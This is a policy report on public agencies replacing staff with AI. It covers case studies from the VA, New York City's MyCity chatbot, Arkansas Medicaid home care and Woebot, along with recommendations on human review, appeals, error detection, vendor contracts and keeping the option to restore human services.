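An older audit shows that human decisions can still be wrong. In 2023 the inspector general found that more than a quarter of 60 high blood pressure claims handled with the automated system were decided wrongly, Fox News reported. The VA has since changed the system, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. These findings do not show that AI caused the errors veterans now report, because new staff, quotas and compulsory overtime changed the work over the same period. The VA could test the tool by having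 the inspector general's auditors grade similar claims decided with and without it.

#### Decisions that no person reviewed

At a July 2026 hearing, the VA's acting deputy chief information officer said a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. For a separate benefit, paid to the families of veterans who died because of their service, VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that a rule-based system granted some claims with no human involvement.

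The system could only grant claims and sent the rest to staff, so its mistakes seldom deprived an eligible family of money. The evidence supported most of its estimated 8,100 grants in the year to August 2024. But at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault, such as failing to list the evidence or the findings in the family's favour. At least 2% led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million.

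People could have caught these faults. An analyst reported in April 2020 that decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and the VA closed the report that month without acting. The VA's quality reviewers then used a shorter checklist for automated claims than for manual ones. The shorter list left out most of the legal requirements for the letters.

Another VA system, which handled burial benefits, prematurely denied some claims for transporting a veteran's remains that should have gone to an employee, according to MeriTalk. The inspector general estimated that the system processed 79% of transport claims improperly.

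A 2022 law required the VA to give Congress a plan for modernising its claims systems, on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". The plan did not disclose that the VA already granted some death claims through end-to-end automation. The inspector general told the VA to ask its lawyers whether the plan complied with the law.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 will require organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For AI that public bodies use to decide who gets essential benefits, both articles will apply from 2 December 2027, following the postponement in July 2026.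 Neither article sets a minimum review time, but an auditor could reasonably argue that 3.6 minutes per case is not adequate support.

An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, a decision may still count as solely automated even if a person routinely signs off on the AI's recommendation.

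Under M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025, US federal agencies must test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. They must also train the staff who use it, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing for a particular use if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. An agency with too few reviewers could claim that human oversight is such an impediment, so auditors should ask to see the waivers and check whether the agency first tried to find more reviewers.

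M-25-21 doesn't bind the states, which run food aid and Medicaid. Federal food-aid law requires states to use merit-system staff, meaning public employees hired under civil service rules, to certify applicants. Medicaid rules let states delegate eligibility decisions only to government agencies that hire on merit. These rules restrict who makes the decision but don't specify how closely that person must examine what software has prepared. Indiana's remote system failed even though state employees made the final eligibility decisions.

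### Choosing what the reviewers check

The table compares four ways an agency that cannot review every decision properly could use its six remaining reviewers. It assumes that 180 of the 600 daily decisions are refusals, and that 10% of refusals and 10% of approvals are wrong. It also assumes that reviewers search as in the earlier example, so they find 83% of errors in a 12-minute review, and that a predictive score can pick out 180 cases that contain half of all the errors.

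| What reviewers check | Errors found, out of 60 | Wrong refusals found, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, for 3.6 minutes | 7 | 2 |
| 180 random cases, for 12 minutes | 15 | 5 |
| The 180 riskiest cases, for 12 minutes | 25 | 8 |
| All 180 refusals, for 12 minutes | 15 | 15 |

Reviewing every case finds the fewest errors, but it is the only option that lets the agency say a person checked each decision. Reviewing refusals is better than reviewing risky cases if one wrong refusal does more harm than about 2.3 wrong approvals. It usually will, since a refused family may be unable to pay for food.

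#### Reviewing every adverse decision

This rule should cover reductions, terminations and demands for repayment as well as refusals, and no adverse decision should take effect until a person has reviewed it. Australia's Robodebt did roughly the opposite when it dropped staff checks on debts. The VA's system for death claims shows how an agency can automate approvals and leave the rest to people. Because reviewers see only adverse decisions, however, they will miss approvals that pay someone too little.

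#### Risk-based review

Chohlas-Wood simulated ways of checking food-aid cases before payment. Under his main assumptions, using a risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with an AI that flags specific discrepancies. He assumes that a flag takes five minutes to check, that 80% of flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real ones, which comes to about 7.7 corrections an hour. A reviewer with only a risk score has to search each part of a case, at ten minutes a part, and may find nothing.

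The simulation is a good reason to run a trial, but it doesn't show that such an AI exists, because Chohlas-Wood assumed its accuracy. An AI that reads only the case file can't detect a job the applicant never mentioned. His data, like the official error rate, cover only households that receive food aid, so a risk score trained on them can't identify which refusals were wrong.

#### Random audits

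Random audits find few errors, but they are the only option here that gives an unbiased estimate of how many there are. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of 150 contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

By the rule of three, an audit of about 300 cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the error rate is 1%. This assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 83%, for example, the chance falls to 92%, and the agency needs about 360 cases to restore it to 95%. Auditors should therefore get more time per case than ordinary reviewers and should not see the AI's reasoning until they have reached their own view.

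Reviewing a sample of 150 cases a month at 12 minutes each takes 30 hours, about 4% of the six reviewers' time. An agency that already reviews every refusal should still spend that time on approvals, because its reviewers would otherwise never see them. It can also use the results to decide when to reduce checking, as Utah does when it moves physicians from reviewing every prescription to reviewing samples.

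#### Limits on volume

If a proper review takes 12 minutes, a reviewer working six hours can do 30 a day, and the agency can make that the limit. If the AI proposes 240 refusals in a day, six reviewers can review 180 and the other 60 wait. People already receiving benefits should keep getting them during the wait. New applicants would still suffer from the delay, so the agency needs a deadline and money for extra reviewers when the queue grows.

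Managers may resist a limit on each reviewer's daily cases because the staff shortage would then show up in waiting times, which the VA's quotas were meant to reduce. Without a limit, the shortage shortens each review, and nobody outside the office can see it. The agency should publish how many cases each reviewer handles a day, the median time they spend on each, and how often they overturn the AI.

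## Finding errors and giving people a way to appeal

Human review can catch errors before a decision takes effect, but reviewers miss some, and nobody reviews most chatbot answers. An organisation therefore also needs ways to find mistakes afterwards. Public services traditionally had at least five such ways, and most depended on staff.

### How errors used to come to light

| Who noticed | What this depended on | What happens when budgets fall |
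|---|---|---|
| A caseworker who doubted a figure | Someone who saw the file and knew the rules | This check goes with the job |
| A supervisor | Several staff reporting the same problem | Managers see only the system's totals |
| A person who complained | A phone line or counter, and someone to read complaints | Fewer people get through to complain |
| A tribunal or court | A claimant who understood the decision, often with a lawyer's help | The tribunal survives, but fewer people reach it |
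| An auditor or inspector | Independent staff and good records | Governments may cut these staff too |

None of these was dependable. Kevin Grifka took his pay stubs to Michigan's unemployment office three times without success, and Australia's welfare agency kept averaging incomes after tribunals had rejected debts based on the method. But an error usually had several chances to be noticed. An agency without caseworkers relies much more on complaints, appeals and audits.

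### Cuts to oversight bodies

Inspectors general, the independent auditors and investigators attached to US federal agencies, produced much of the evidence on Social Security's phone line and on automated claims for veterans' families. By 31 May 2026, the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). Between October 2025 and March 2026, these offices issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–24.

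A 43-day government shutdown took up almost a quarter of those six months and may explain part of the drop. Staff cuts probably explain some of it too, because the three offices that lost the most staff (Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development) also had the steepest drops in investigative reports, from 54% to 59%. The figures count every report equally, regardless of importance, and don't cover Social Security, which isn't a Cabinet department.

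The administration also blocked 2026 funding for the council that supports inspectors general, then backed down under pressure from Senate Republicans, according to Government Executive (2026). The council's staff help run the hotlines that take tips, CBS News reports.

Some smaller offices lost nearly all their staff. Michigan Public reports that the office of the ombudsman for immigration detention, which Congress set up to help detainees when officials mistreat them, went from more than 100 staff at the start of 2025 to five a year later and has since shut. The government said the cuts to such offices saved money and called them "internal adversaries that slow down operations". The Social Security Administration closed its civil rights office in February 2025, the year it expanded its automated phone agent. In *Social Security Dissolves Duplicative Office* (2025), the agency presented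 the closure as a way to improve its operations.

The Department of Education's civil rights office investigates complaints of discrimination in schools and colleges. GAO's *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights* (2026) reports that in March 2025 the department sent layoff notices to 299 of its roughly 575 staff and closed seven of its 12 regional offices. Over the next six months the office received 9,269 complaints and resolved 7,072, about 90% of them by dismissal. The dismissal rate was already 81% in 2019–20, and staff can dismiss a complaint for many legitimate reasons, so the figures don't show that the cuts led to wrong dismissals.

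Officials told GAO that the office had kept up with its workload. But its caseload grew by about 98 cases a week between late June and late September. The department spent between $28.5 million and $38 million paying staff it had barred from working, then cancelled the layoffs in January 2026.

### Clinical software in the English health service

The law can also require a safety check when there are too few people to carry it out. England's National Health Service (NHS) has two mandatory standards for digital tools used in care. One requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of its product, and the other requires each organisation that uses the product to assess the risks in its own setting. Manufacturers must also appoint a clinical safety officer to oversee this work, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

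No central body checks whether anyone complies with the two clinical safety standards for digital health technology. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues therefore sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. The 178 organisations that gave usable figures reported 14,747 tools in use, with each product counted once for every organisation that used it. Among the tools with safety data, 17.3% met both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance.

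A missing assessment does not prove that a tool is dangerous, and the figures cover all kinds of software, not only AI. But without an assessment, the organisation has no record of what could go wrong or who should watch for it. Errors found late also take a lot of work to correct. After a coding error in QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, clinicians had to review patients it had wrongly scored over seven years.

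The researchers' follow-up, BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, reports a shortage of clinical safety officers. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers each, and most officers did the work on top of another job. With an average of 107 tools per trust, each full-time officer would have about 82 tools to cover and roughly 20 working hours a year for each. The researchers want England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, to enforce the standards. They also propose a professional career path for the role, because enforcement alone would not give the officers more time.

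### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in September 2023. In 2024, reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it with ordinary questions. Some answers stated that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Others suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The reporters found these errors using only the public website.

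Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers, added a warning not to treat them as legal advice, and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's* (2025) describes another test of the chatbot by the city's auditors. When they asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. It failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors used a more usual word order. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the reply. The auditors warned that these differences could disadvantage people with learning disabilities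 and people who speak English as a second language.

The technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of exchanges the system recorded, not the number of questions people asked. Based on the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one for structured testing of the chatbot.

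Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, facing a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' stories and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). On 28 January, Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, as VICE's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* (2026) reports. By 4 February, the city had taken the chatbot down and was sending visitors to its main website.

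The chatbot ran for more than two years, most of that time after the reporters had published its errors. The city could close it easily because doing so saved money. If the chatbot had replaced a team of advisers, closing it would have forced the city to pay to rehire them or leave callers with no service, and the errors might have lasted longer.

### Why complaint counts mislead

In July and August 2025, people asked the MyCity chatbot more than 2,200 questions. They rated only 70 of the answers, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The technology office divided the negative ratings by the total number of questions and reported about 2% negative feedback, while the auditors divided them by the 70 ratings and reported 71%.

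The auditors were right that users who gave no feedback weren't necessarily satisfied, but their figure doesn't describe all users, because annoyed people may be more likely to click to give feedback. Between 2% and 99% of the answers could have been unsatisfactory, depending on what the users who gave no feedback thought. Users who believed a wrong answer would have had no reason to complain. The office could have graded 200 randomly chosen answers instead of relying on feedback.

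Michigan provides stronger evidence that people harmed by wrong decisions often don't appeal. The state later reviewed fraud findings that no one had appealed and reversed about 70% of them, or about 44,000. The lack of an appeal was therefore not a reliable sign that a decision was correct.

The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = wrong decisions × share who notice × share of those who complain

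Complaints can fall even as errors rise, so a manager who tracks only complaints could mistake a worse service for a better one. Suppose, for illustration, that an office makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year. Half the people affected notice, and 20% of those complain, so the office receives 100 complaints. It then replaces its staff with AI and closes its counter. Wrong decisions double to 2,000, but only 40% of the people affected notice, and only 5% of those complain because it is harder to reach anyone. Complaints fall by 60%, to 40.

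Surveys can have the same fault. Social Security, for example, left callers who dealt only with automation out of its main survey. Organisations also can't count on someone like Sharon Maxwell, who exposed the eating-disorder chatbot because she knew enough to recognise bad advice and kept screenshots.

### The Arkansas home-care case

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as bathing, eating and getting out of bed. State nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm that put people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Almost half of those in the programme had their care reduced, according to *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a later case decided by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit.

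Seven people who sued alleged they had lost an average of 43% of their hours of care, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Midpage's case summary (2017) lists the effects they described, including going without food, lying in soiled clothing and a greater risk of falls. State officials called the new method more objective and said many people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state could not produce data on either the increases or the cuts, University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports.

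#### What the courts required

The first successful challenges concerned how the state explained its cuts. In June 2016 a state hearing officer overturned the cut to one recipient's hours because the state had not adequately explained it. After a trial that October, a federal judge made the same finding for another recipient, Ethel Jacobs, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The judge ordered the state to write notices in plain terms, explain why it was reducing benefits, refer to the method it used and be as specific as practicable about the person's health. If the state had applied the hearing officer's finding to everyone's notices in June, it might have avoided losing on that point in October.

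In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Jacobs won only on notice. A federal judge in the Eastern District of Arkansas dismissed her claim about the standards the state used to set hours. An explanation does not make the formula fair, though it can show someone which fact to challenge.

In a separate state court case in May 2018, a judge ruled that the state had not properly announced the algorithm when it adopted the rule, and barred the state from using it until it did so, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. Later that week the state's Legislative Council approved an emergency rule authorising the algorithm. Officials afterwards said that the judge's rulings and federal guidance left them no way to enrol new people or do regular reassessments. By then 870 applications were unprocessed and 1,360 people were due for an annual assessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.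 The state's highest court eventually accepted the emergency rule, the newspaper reports. An agency could reduce the risk of such a standstill by agreeing in advance with its funder how staff may decide cases by hand if a court stops the software.

#### Cuts during the appeal

In January 2019 the state introduced a different assessment tool, which also used an algorithm. Medicaid rules require ten days' notice of a cut and forbid the state from making the cut while a timely appeal is pending. Three people appealed in time and lost their care anyway, for two to three months. The state said this was a mistake. The lawsuit alleged that at least 30 people had lost care in the same way, and that the state restored it only after a lawyer contacted the state.

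Arkansas settled in 2023 for $460,000, including $120,000 for each of the three, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). The state agreed to continue benefits automatically for anyone who appeals in time, unless the person opts out. It also extended the appeal period from 30 days to 35 and agreed to report the number of timely appeals to Legal Aid every quarter.

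### An appeal that works with few staff

A person must learn of the decision before it takes effect, through a channel they use. Michigan posted its questions to online accounts that people no longer used. An agency can send a letter as well as a text message, and have someone phone if neither gets a reply.

The notice of a decision should give the facts the agency relied on, where it got them, and the rule it applied. For example, it could say: "We cut your care from 40 hours a week to 32 because our nurse recorded on 3 March that you can eat without help." The reader can tell at once whether the nurse's record is true. If a language model writes the notice, it should work from the stored facts and rule, which makes it less likely to invent a reason.

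**Continued payment.** If payments continue during an appeal, the agency bears the cost of any delay instead of the claimant, which gives it a reason to hear appeals quickly. Suppose 150 people appeal in a month, each receives $300 a month, a hearing takes two months, and 60 of them win. Continuing the payments costs $54,000 for the 90 who lose, and it saves the other 60 from going without $600 each. Some programmes can reclaim the money from people who lose, so the notice must warn claimants of this. New applicants have no payments to continue, so they need a firm deadline for a decision on their appeal.

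The notice needs a phone number for someone who can correct a fact and restore a payment without a hearing. The 30 people in Arkansas apparently needed a lawyer to reach a human. The German Marshall Fund's essay on local government argues that people should not have to beg a chatbot to speak to a human.

These requirements take staff time. If an agency makes 3,000 adverse decisions a month, people appeal 5% of them and each appeal takes two hours, the agency needs about two full-time staff to handle appeals. Clearer notices might double both the appeals and the staff needed. An agency therefore saves money by writing unclear notices, so a legislature or court should set the rules for notices, not the agency's managers.

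### Cheap ways to look for errors

An organisation that can't rely on complaints has to look for mistakes itself. The hours in the table are rough estimates for a medium-sized service.

| Check | Work per month | Hours | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 50 questions, each in four wordings | 17 | Errors in people's own accounts |
| Calls to people who dropped out | 200 people, 15 minutes each | 50 | People who don't answer |
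| Public error log | Recording and updating faults | 8 | Faults nobody has found |
| Incident reports | 20 reports, one hour each | 20 | Harm that nobody recognises |

The total is 95 hours, or about 60% of one full-time job.

#### Test questions

The test questions should include misspellings, unusual word order and phrases that real callers use, since these changed the MyCity chatbot's answers. Testers should ask each question more than once and add every past failure to the test. A script can put the questions to a text chatbot every night, but a specialist has to decide the right answers and update them when the rules change. For a phone line, some of the test callers should have strong accents or speech impairments.

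#### People who dropped out

Follow-up calls should include people who abandoned a call or a form as well as those whose benefits ended. The caller should ask what the person did next and whether they still need help. Suppose staff reach only 100 of 200 people whose benefits ended, and 20 of those 100 still qualify. The share of all 200 who still qualify could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how many of the other 100 do. The agency would learn more by trying those 100 again, by letter or through another agency that knows them, than by calling 100 new people.

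#### A public error log

The log should give the date of each fault, what the system did, how many people it affected and when the organisation fixed it. The organisation should say how it calculates the system's accuracy and keep to that method. New York's technology office kept weekly reports on its chatbot. Its August 2025 report recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors found them easily. If the log is public, reporters, charities and lawyers can compare it with what their sources and clients tell them. Managers may fear that the log will attract lawsuits, but it could also help the organisation defend itself if it shows prompt repairs.

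#### Incident reports

Staff, users and suppliers should all be able to report an incident to someone outside the project team, who must answer by a set date. This rule might have stopped the VA from closing its analyst's report on automated death claims without acting on it. Contracts should require a supplier to report serious faults that other customers find in the same product. The organisation must also record which version of the system handled each case, or it can't find everyone affected by a fault.

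## Deciding whether the replacement should stay

After a year of test questions, follow-up calls and appeals, an organisation should know roughly how many people its AI helps and harms. It can then restore the human service, keep the AI alongside human staff, or make the replacement permanent. If it puts off the decision, the replacement will probably become permanent anyway, because a stopgap gets harder to reverse the longer it runs.

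### Why stopgaps last

Suppose a helpline spends $800,000 a year on 20 advisers and replaces them with an AI that costs $100,000 a year. The managers report a saving of $700,000, and the funder spends it on something else. The next budget starts from $100,000. Anyone who wants the advisers back must now ask for eight times the current budget, even though the advisers would cost the same as before.

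*Congress Needs to Address the Trump Administration Turmoil*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a US think tank critical of the cuts, describes a similar reset at Social Security. The administration cut the agency's staff in 2025 and then asked Congress for a 2026 budget that matched the smaller workforce. It also proposed freezing the customer service budget for a third year, which would keep it about a quarter lower than 15 years earlier, even though the number of beneficiaries had grown by nearly 17 million.

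Former staff also find other work. In *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short of expectations*, Jacobs reports that the analytics firm Visier studied 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the same employer. At that rate, the helpline would get back one of its 20 advisers. It might do better if it asked them all, since some of the workers who didn't return in Visier's study may not have been asked.

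New staff are harder to train once the trainers have left. When the eating-disorder charity laid off its paid helpline staff, it lost the people who could have trained new volunteers. At Social Security, the cuts eliminated most of the regional staff who answered complex policy questions for local offices, and CBPP reports that front-line staff were already struggling with the most difficult cases. New clerks would have fewer experts to learn from, and written procedures rarely cover everything the old staff did.

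### Evidence on rehiring

Most evidence on reversals comes from private firms. The payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted that using a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short. The Associated Press reporter Bussewitz (2026) gives both examples in *What to consider if a company ... wants you back* and notes that it is hard to know how common such reversals are.

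Careerminds, which sells workforce-planning tools, surveyed 600 human resources leaders whose organisations had laid people off in the previous year. According to HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, 35.6% of organisations that had cut jobs because of AI had rehired for more than half of those roles, and another 32.7% for between a quarter and a half. The HR Digest reports that 52.1% rehired within six months. According to People Matters, nearly 31% said rehiring had cost more than the cuts had saved.

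These figures may be too high, since Careerminds benefits if employers become nervous about layoffs. TechSpot reports that in a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, about 29% of companies had rehired for the exact roles they had eliminated.

Workers who do come back may cost more. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes a survey by the assessment company SHL of workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return. Of these workers, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted assurances about job security. A public agency with fixed pay scales and a hiring freeze may be unable to offer either. The research firm Forrester expects many jobs to return offshore or at lower wages, according to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. Agencies can't do that with food-aid decisions, which US law reserves for public employees.

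Public bodies also have less reason than firms to reverse a replacement, because a benefits agency saves money when claimants give up, while a firm loses revenue when customers do. Indiana returned to local offices about two years after its remote system began, yet its Medicaid enrolment may still have been lower four years later. Quebec, which abolished its assigned caseworkers, has spent millions on a private firm to handle the extra phone calls, according to Policy Options. Canada's tax agency recovered quickly in 2025, partly because it kept on hundreds of agents before their contracts ran out.

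### When restoring the old service would harm users

Some human services were poor before they closed, and AI may now do better. Canada's tax agents, for example, got most of the auditors' test questions on individual tax wrong, and a current model could plausibly answer such questions better than hurried staff. Many of the firms that rehired staff had used older AI, so their regrets are weak evidence about today's models.

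In the earlier example of 10,000 callers, the human line helped 1,080 and harmed about 11. Suppose a newer AI helps 2,000 and harms 50. If one harm cancels out the benefit of helping 20 people, the AI's net benefit is equivalent to helping 1,000 people, and the human line's to helping about 860. Restoring the line would then leave callers worse off on average and cost more. If one harm cancels out the benefit of helping more than about 23 people, the human line is better.

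To show that the AI is better, an organisation needs to compare it with a human service that it could realistically run well, not the neglected one it closed. It can do this by sending a random share of callers to a small team of trained staff, then asking all callers a month later whether they still have the problem. Detecting the difference between a service that solves 20% of problems and one that solves 25% takes about 1,100 callers in each group.

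A sample of 1,100 AI callers is far too small to compare serious harms. If the AI harmed 0.5% of callers, only five or six people in the sample would be harmed, so the organisation must follow up many more of the AI's users. It should also report separate results for people with disabilities or limited English. If people value the service because someone listens to them, the organisation should ask which kind of service they want before they try the AI, since using it can change their preference.

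| What the comparison finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Staff do better overall | Restore the human line and use the AI only for people staff can't reach |
| Staff do better on some tasks or for some groups | Keep both and divide the work |
| The AI does at least as well for every main group, and its harms are below the limit | Make the AI permanent, with people for crises and appeals |
| The data are too thin to tell | Extend the stopgap once, and pay for the missing comparison |

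Keeping both the AI and human staff may often be the best choice. Fortune (2026) describes a Gartner study in which companies with high and low returns from AI had cut staff at nearly the same rate, and the highest gains came from using AI to make workers more productive. However, the study did not measure benefits to the people these companies serve.

### When the AI is withdrawn

An organisation that replaces its staff with AI can lose the AI too. Woebot was a therapy chatbot meant partly for people waiting to see a psychologist or between appointments, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*. Akron Children's (2024), a hospital system in Ohio, signed a three-year agreement to offer it to teenagers. The service was due to start that October in three rural counties in a region where mental health staff are hard to recruit.

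The following April, Woebot's maker announced that it would retire the app on 30 June 2025, about nine months after the planned start. Users had about two months to download their conversations, and the company promised to anonymise account data after 31 July, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Aguilar reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025) that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements.

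Akron had offered Woebot alongside therapy, so it still had clinicians when the app closed. An organisation that had dismissed its clinicians would have had two months to find new ones. In June 2026 Akron began recommending another service, Sonar, at five practices. Sonar's trained human coaches answer teenagers' texts at any hour, and AI only supports the coaches, according to *Akron Children's partners with Sonar Mental Health* (2026).

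A supplier can also have a good reason to close quickly. Fortune (2025) reports that the founder of Yara AI, a small therapy app, shut it down because he decided it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. No contract should force a supplier to keep running a tool it considers unsafe, so the organisation needs somewhere to send its users the day the tool closes.

#### The dispute over Character.AI's chats

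Character.AI, which ran companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Although it was not a public service, some users had treated its chatbots as therapists and confided in them much as they might in a helpline. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, the day-old Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million for its app and user data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made the company disclose that it was the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

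Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.AI's user data. The data included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and the buyer had no obligation to protect the chats (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*). The attorneys general said the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The company's standard sale contract omitted all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

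Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, on the grounds that the new owner will keep the platform running. The new owner will receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but not those of users under 18. The states' objections may have helped protect the minors' data. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

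### What the contract should say

A supplier can also raise its price. If the helpline's supplier triples its charge to $300,000 a year, that is still $500,000 less than employing 20 advisers. Dismissing the staff therefore weakens the helpline's bargaining position. A second supplier that could take over within a month would probably limit the price better than any contract clause.

| Subject | What the contract should require |
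|---|---|
| Price | A fixed price for the term and a cap on increases at renewal |
| Notice | At least as long as the organisation needs to hire and train staff, unless the tool is unsafe |
| Data | The organisation controls the conversations, and the supplier may not sell them or pass them to a new owner without its consent |
| Handover | The supplier provides approved answers, call-routing rules and test results in a form that others can use, and runs its system alongside the new one for a period |

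A bankrupt supplier may be unable to keep these promises. The organisation should keep its own up-to-date copies of everything in the last row, and own the phone number and web address so that it can redirect people at once. It should also make the supplier delete old conversations regularly so that they cannot be sold later.

### Terms that keep the choice open

An end date for the AI replacement matters only if something happens when it arrives. Funding for human staff could return by default on that date unless an outside reviewer has approved another year of the AI service. The AI should keep running until those staff are ready, so that a late review doesn't cut anyone off.

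The organisation also needs a reserve of trained staff. Suppose that training takes three months, each adviser can train three recruits at a time, and recruits are easy to find and all finish the course. Five advisers could then rebuild the team of 20 in three months. Two advisers would need six months, because they could train only six recruits in the first three. With nobody left, the organisation must first find trainers elsewhere. If training takes a year, as it does for 911 operators in Los Angeles, two advisers would need two years.

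Reserve staff can take callers in crisis, grade the AI's answers and handle the random share of calls needed for the comparison. This work also keeps their skills up to date.

Five advisers would cost $200,000 a year, and three months' wages for 15 trainees would cost $150,000. If the budget has a separate line for each, the helpline still saves $350,000 in the first year and $500,000 a year after that, provided it doesn't need the training money. A charity that can't afford five advisers could keep two for $80,000. The funder should hold the training money so that managers can't spend it during the next shortfall.

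The organisation should publish the conditions for withdrawing the AI before it launches. New York City had no such rule for its MyCity chatbot, and kept it running for longer after reporters exposed its errors than before. For a helpline with a harm limit of 0.4%, the trigger might be three harms among 750 people followed up. An AI that harms 0.1% of users would have about a 4% chance of reaching this trigger, and one that harms 1% would have about a 98% chance. An AI exactly at the limit would reach it 58% of the time, so the first response should be an urgent review and more human checking. A single death linked to the AI's advice should immediately suspend it for similar callers, with staff or another helpline taking their calls.

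The reviewer should be someone outside the organisation that made the saving, such as an auditor, the funder or a similar organisation elsewhere. Managers whose budgets depend on the saving have a reason to accept weak evidence that the AI is working. The reviewer needs the raw records and the power to release the money set aside to restore the human service, and should publish the findings. Where governments have cut their auditors, two agencies could review each other's services, but an outside specialist should grade some of the cases because each agency might go easy on the other.
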